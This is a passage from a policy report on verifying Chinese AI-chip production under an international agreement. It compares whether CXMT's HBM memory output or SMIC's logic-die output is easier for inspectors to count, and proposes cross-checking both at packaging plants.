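China's state-secrets law is a more formal obstacle. It covers economic and scientific as well as military information, so an employee who gave production figures to a foreign inspector could face prosecution. The Chinese government could remove that risk by authorising the disclosures when it joined the agreement, preferably in a domestic law that protected employees. The United States passed a law of this kind in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

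The fear of sanctions is harder to address. Inspectors on the factory floor could see which foreign tools CXMT uses, and the US government could then press the suppliers' governments to block spare parts. Covering the machines' labels would help a little, but an expert would still recognise many of the machines. A high output figure could also prompt new American controls.

A neutral agency could keep the detailed figures and tell governments only whether CXMT's declaration was accurate and whether its output was within the agreed limit. That would suit CXMT, but it conflicts with the MIRI draft, which expects the United States and China to verify each other's compliance independently because neither would fully trust an outside body. The United States could promise not to use inspection data for export controls, but China would struggle to prove a violation.

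Beijing might accept more risk if the same rules applied to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China would then learn as much about foreign HBM production as other countries learned about Chinese production. But those three companies have more advanced processes to protect than CXMT, so they might object even more strongly.

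## Whether memory output is easier to verify than logic output

An inspection agency with limited staff might have to concentrate on either CXMT's memory or SMIC's logic dies. None of the proposals discussed above compares the two directly. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM, logic dies and the steps that follow them, without ranking them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat memory, logic, packaging and lithography machines as one concentrated supply chain. The comparison below is therefore this report's own judgement, based on other people's figures.

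### SMIC's advanced capacity

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Advanced wafers are those made on 7-nanometre-class or better processes, which SMIC uses for Ascend dies and high-end phone chips.

They wrote that Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of these wafers a month, which would produce "millions" of dies a month. They probably meant millions a year. About 80 of the 910C's large dies fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million, and many of those fail. At the 18% yield in Epoch AI's example, they would produce about 290,000 working dies a month, or 3.5 million a year.

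They also wrote that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could supply more than a million dies. Whether this is true depends on the chip. Five per cent of 60,000 wafers a month is 3,000. In a year, that would supply about 1.8 million of the smaller Ascend 950 dies at a 35% yield, but only about 520,000 910C dies at 18%.

Ascend's share has been small partly because phone chips are more profitable. Their dies are much smaller, so a higher proportion of them work. Both products can come from the same line. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process, which Epoch AI also lists for the Ascend 950. Other companies want the same capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls the limited supply of that capacity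 a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability.

SMIC's accounts do not show how it divides this capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes its older processes. According to *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (Gasgoo, 2026), SMIC divides its revenue among phones, computers, consumer electronics, wearables, and industrial and automotive chips. It has no separate category for AI accelerators, so its accounts do not give an upper limit for Ascend dies comparable to the rough one that CXMT's accounts gave for its HBM sales in 2025.

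Huawei is also building its own factories. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A year later, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that these factories could produce more than SMIC by 2026. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. Huawei's factories may be late, or James may have left them out because they do not make chips for other companies. If they had matched SMIC's capacity, China's advanced capacity would be about 120,000 wafers a month instead of 60,000.

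Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. At an illustrative $10,000 per wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers holding about 4 million dies. The two figures are compatible, because about 72% of the dies would have to work to yield 2.9 million, which is plausible for a mature process.

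### The dispute over 2025 output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he said Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000".

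Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000, four times the official figure, which they called much too low. Epoch AI later estimated 2025 production at 800,000.

Part of the gap may arise because shipments include accelerators with TSMC dies, which a figure for Chinese production capacity might leave out. If SMIC made enough dies for 200,000 accelerators, Huawei could have built the other 605,000 from its TSMC stock. Even if all 605,000 were 910Cs, they would have used about 1.5 million dies, including those lost in packaging, or roughly half of the stock.

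But Patel and colleagues also disagreed with Kessler about SMIC. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910Bs, about seven times the official figure. This forecast is hard to reconcile with their estimate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends if its HBM supply had been unlimited. Packaging losses of about 20% would reduce 1.5 million to roughly that total, but then the total could not include any accelerators with TSMC dies.

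The disagreement mattered because estimates of Huawei's capacity reportedly played a part in a White House decision on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, a decision that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) discusses in a letter. A later report from the committee said that SMIC had not yet reached volume production of advanced logic, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 45,000 wafers a month.

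Estimates for 2026 also vary widely. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents" from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The B300 is an Nvidia chip with 6.75 times the peak computing power of an Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. If the think tank used that ratio, its range corresponds to 420,000 to 1.08 million Ascend 950s.

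The highest forecast of China's HBM output for 2026, in gigabytes, is 3.5 times the lowest, a spread similar to the factor of four among the 2025 estimates for Ascend chips. Memory was harder to forecast because the production line barely existed, while the Ascend estimates covered a year that was already half over. But all three memory forecasts now look too high, because CXMT started late. These forecasts are little evidence that outsiders can estimate memory output more accurately than logic output.

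### How the two compare

| Test | Memory | Logic | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | CXMT, XMC, possibly others, and their packaging partners | SMIC and Huawei's own factories | Logic, for now |
| Switching from civilian products | Requires TSV and stacking tools | Requires a change of photomasks | Memory |
| Physical signs of AI use | TSVs and stacked dies | Large dies with a particular layout | Memory |
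| Uncertainty of yield | Reports of 20% to 30% | No published measurement | Neither |
| Hidden stock | Part of 13 million foreign stacks | Part of 2.9 million TSMC dies | Neither |
| Substitutes | LPDDR | None within an accelerator | Logic |
| Traceable equipment | Small tools from many suppliers | Large imported lithography machines | Logic |

The best argument that memory output is easier to verify is that a DRAM line needs extra tools before it can make HBM. An inspector who finds no TSV or stacking tools at a site can conclude that it isn't making HBM. SMIC, by contrast, can switch its N+3 line from phone chips to Ascend dies on the same machines by changing the photomasks.

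Logic dies have visible signs too, but these are harder to interpret. About 140 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer, compared with about 460 phone dies of 137 mm², so an inspector could tell the two wafers apart by counting the dies. But a large die might also belong to a server processor or a network switch. To be sure, the inspector would have to compare the circuit layout with a reference design, which Huawei would be reluctant to provide. An inspector can recognise TSVs without knowing the design. Scher and colleagues list large HBM capacity as one of the features that identify a current AI chip.

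Each accelerator needs four or eight memory stacks but only two logic dies, so a cheat would have more memory parts to hide. This helps inspectors less than the counts suggest, because both parts are small. After packaging losses, 10,000 hidden 950DTs would take 50,000 stacks and 25,000 logic dies, and someone could carry either quantity in a suitcase. The difference in wafers is larger, with about 4,100 needed for the memory and about 510 for the logic dies at a 35% yield. But the memory wafers are 1.2% of a month's production at CXMT, and the logic wafers are 0.9% of a month's advanced production at SMIC, so neither diversion would stand out in the total.

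Memory is also the part that currently limits Huawei's output of accelerators with HBM, so a memory count is more useful for estimating output, whereas a limit on logic dies would have to be far below SMIC's capacity to have any effect. This doesn't make memory easier to count, and the advantage would disappear if logic became scarcer. Logic may already be scarce for some companies, since 15 chipmakers are competing for SMIC's capacity.

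Memory output may be harder to verify than logic output because China's ordinary DRAM industry is so large. CXMT's expected 350,000 wafer starts a month are almost six times SMIC's advanced capacity, so CXMT has many more wafers it could convert to HBM. Counting wafers at the TSV machines solves this problem at declared plants, but not at a secret plant, which would need only a few TSV machines and bonding tools and could get its DRAM wafers from CXMT.

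A secret logic factory would be much harder to hide than a secret HBM operation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert factories can't currently produce leading AI chips because they would have to be too large and complex. A secret HBM operation would only need to do the last part of the work, and it could look like one of China's many ordinary packaging plants. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice that wafers were missing at CXMT or find the site through intelligence.

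Logic also has the advantage of fewer declared sites at present. SMIC makes most of China's advanced dies, while HBM may pass through CXMT, XMC and several packaging companies. Epoch AI expects two more memory makers, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Huawei's own logic factories could reverse this advantage if they grow as planned.

Inspectors would also have to decide where one site ends and another begins, because a declaration for one building would mean little if wafers or tools could move to the next. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described two SMIC factories joined by a bridge with an automated track for moving wafers. American rules restricted one building but let the other import equipment for older processes. Patel and colleagues also found an unrestricted company linked to Huawei building a clean room across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of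 advanced logic.

Even so, logic production depends on machines that are relatively easy to trace. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) explains that SMIC and Huawei make AI chips with older immersion scanners, which print circuits using deep ultraviolet light. Most come from the Dutch company ASML. For illustration, if each wafer needs 40 passes through a scanner, and a scanner handles 150 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, SMIC would need about 27 scanners to make 60,000 wafers a month. Scanners are large, cost tens of millions of dollars each and need regular maintenance, so the manufacturer should know where most of them are. An HBM line needs a similar number of bonding machines, but those are far cheaper and come from many suppliers.

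Baker proposed in 2023 that states declare the machines that make AI chips along with the chips themselves. Inspectors could check the declared scanners against ASML's sales records. Inspectors would have to include CXMT's scanners, since DRAM factories use them too and CXMT could transfer some to a logic factory. Chinese-made scanners would weaken the check because ASML would have no sales records for them. In December 2025, Semafor relayed a Reuters investigation which found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine, partly from old ASML components, and aimed to produce working chips with it by 2028.

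The strongest argument against relying on memory is that AI chips can use other memory instead of HBM. An HBM count would probably miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but every 950PR contains logic dies. The supply of ordinary memory is also improving. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of a new DRAM generation in September and introduced two LPDDR chips with higher capacities.

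Yield is about equally hard to verify for memory and logic. American Affairs describes SMIC's yields as often low and inconsistent because the company pushes its lithography machines beyond their intended use. CXMT's yields are also low and changing. A factory could falsify its losses at more stages when making HBM, but logic yield depends on which dies count as good, since Huawei might use a die with a few broken parts in a slower product.

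A false yield would also be about equally hard to notice for memory and logic. In a year with 360,000 HBM wafers, CXMT could hide the memory for 10,000 950DTs by understating its yield by 0.3 percentage points. To hide the matching logic dies, SMIC would have to understate its yield by 0.4 points, reporting 34.6% instead of 35%.

The foreign stocks of dies and HBM are also similar in size. Before losses, 2.9 million TSMC dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, slightly fewer than the 1.6 million that the foreign HBM could equip. TSMC should know how many wafers it sold to Sophgo, but no one could tell from its records, or from Samsung's, how much of either stock remains. New supplies of both dies and HBM may still be arriving. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has continued to get other chips from TSMC through shell companies.

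HBM is easier to identify and count at a declared plant. Logic output gives a better estimate of the total number of accelerators, because Huawei can't replace logic and a secret logic factory would be harder to build than a secret memory factory. If inspectors could monitor only one, memory would be the better choice for an agreement that limits accelerators suited to decode, and logic for one that limits all AI chips.

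### Counting both parts at packaging

Inspectors may not have to choose between verifying memory and verifying logic, because logic dies and HBM stacks are assembled together at the packaging plant. They could count both there and check that the totals are consistent with the number of accelerators.

In a hypothetical year, a packaging plant declares the following production, including packages that failed:

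| Accelerator | Packages assembled | Logic dies used | HBM stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 950DT | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 950PR | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **350,000** | **700,000** | **1,400,000** |

The suppliers' records show that the plant received 700,000 logic dies and 1,440,000 stacks, and its stocks have not changed. The logic figures agree, but 40,000 stacks are missing. One explanation is that 10,000 of the declared 950PRs are really 950DTs, which have the same logic dies but also contain four stacks each. Counting only logic dies would not have revealed this. Inspectors could test this explanation by X-raying a sample of the declared 950PRs.

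The opposite violation would be to make an extra 10,000 950PRs and not declare them. The plant would use 20,000 more logic dies but no more HBM, so only the logic count would show a discrepancy.

Inspectors can do this check without knowing any of the disputed yields. SMIC and CXMT discard their faulty dies and stacks before this stage, so the plant receives only parts that passed their tests. Packaging losses don't distort the comparison either, because a failed package uses as many dies and stacks as a working one. The plant would have to keep its failed packages, and any dies or stacks it damaged before assembly, so that inspectors could count them.

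The check also makes uncertainty about old stocks less serious. Suppose Huawei has hidden 1.3 million HBM2E stacks, enough for 130,000 910Cs after packaging losses, but only 100,000 suitable logic dies. It could build 40,000 910Cs from its hidden parts. To build the other 90,000, it would have to take another 225,000 dies from declared production, where the logic count should reveal the loss.

SMIC and CXMT could still falsify their records together. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of detecting each company's diversion, they would catch at least one 75% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the same government could organise both diversions and warn both companies about inspections. Inspectors should therefore compare each company's deliveries with its own wafer and scrap records before comparing the companies with each other.

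A secret packaging plant would be a greater danger, because its parts would never appear in the declared plant's records. It could be small, since 10,000 accelerators a year is fewer than 30 a day. But it would still need dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, and inspectors would have the best chance of noticing the diversion at those companies. The packaging count could therefore only supplement monitoring at both.
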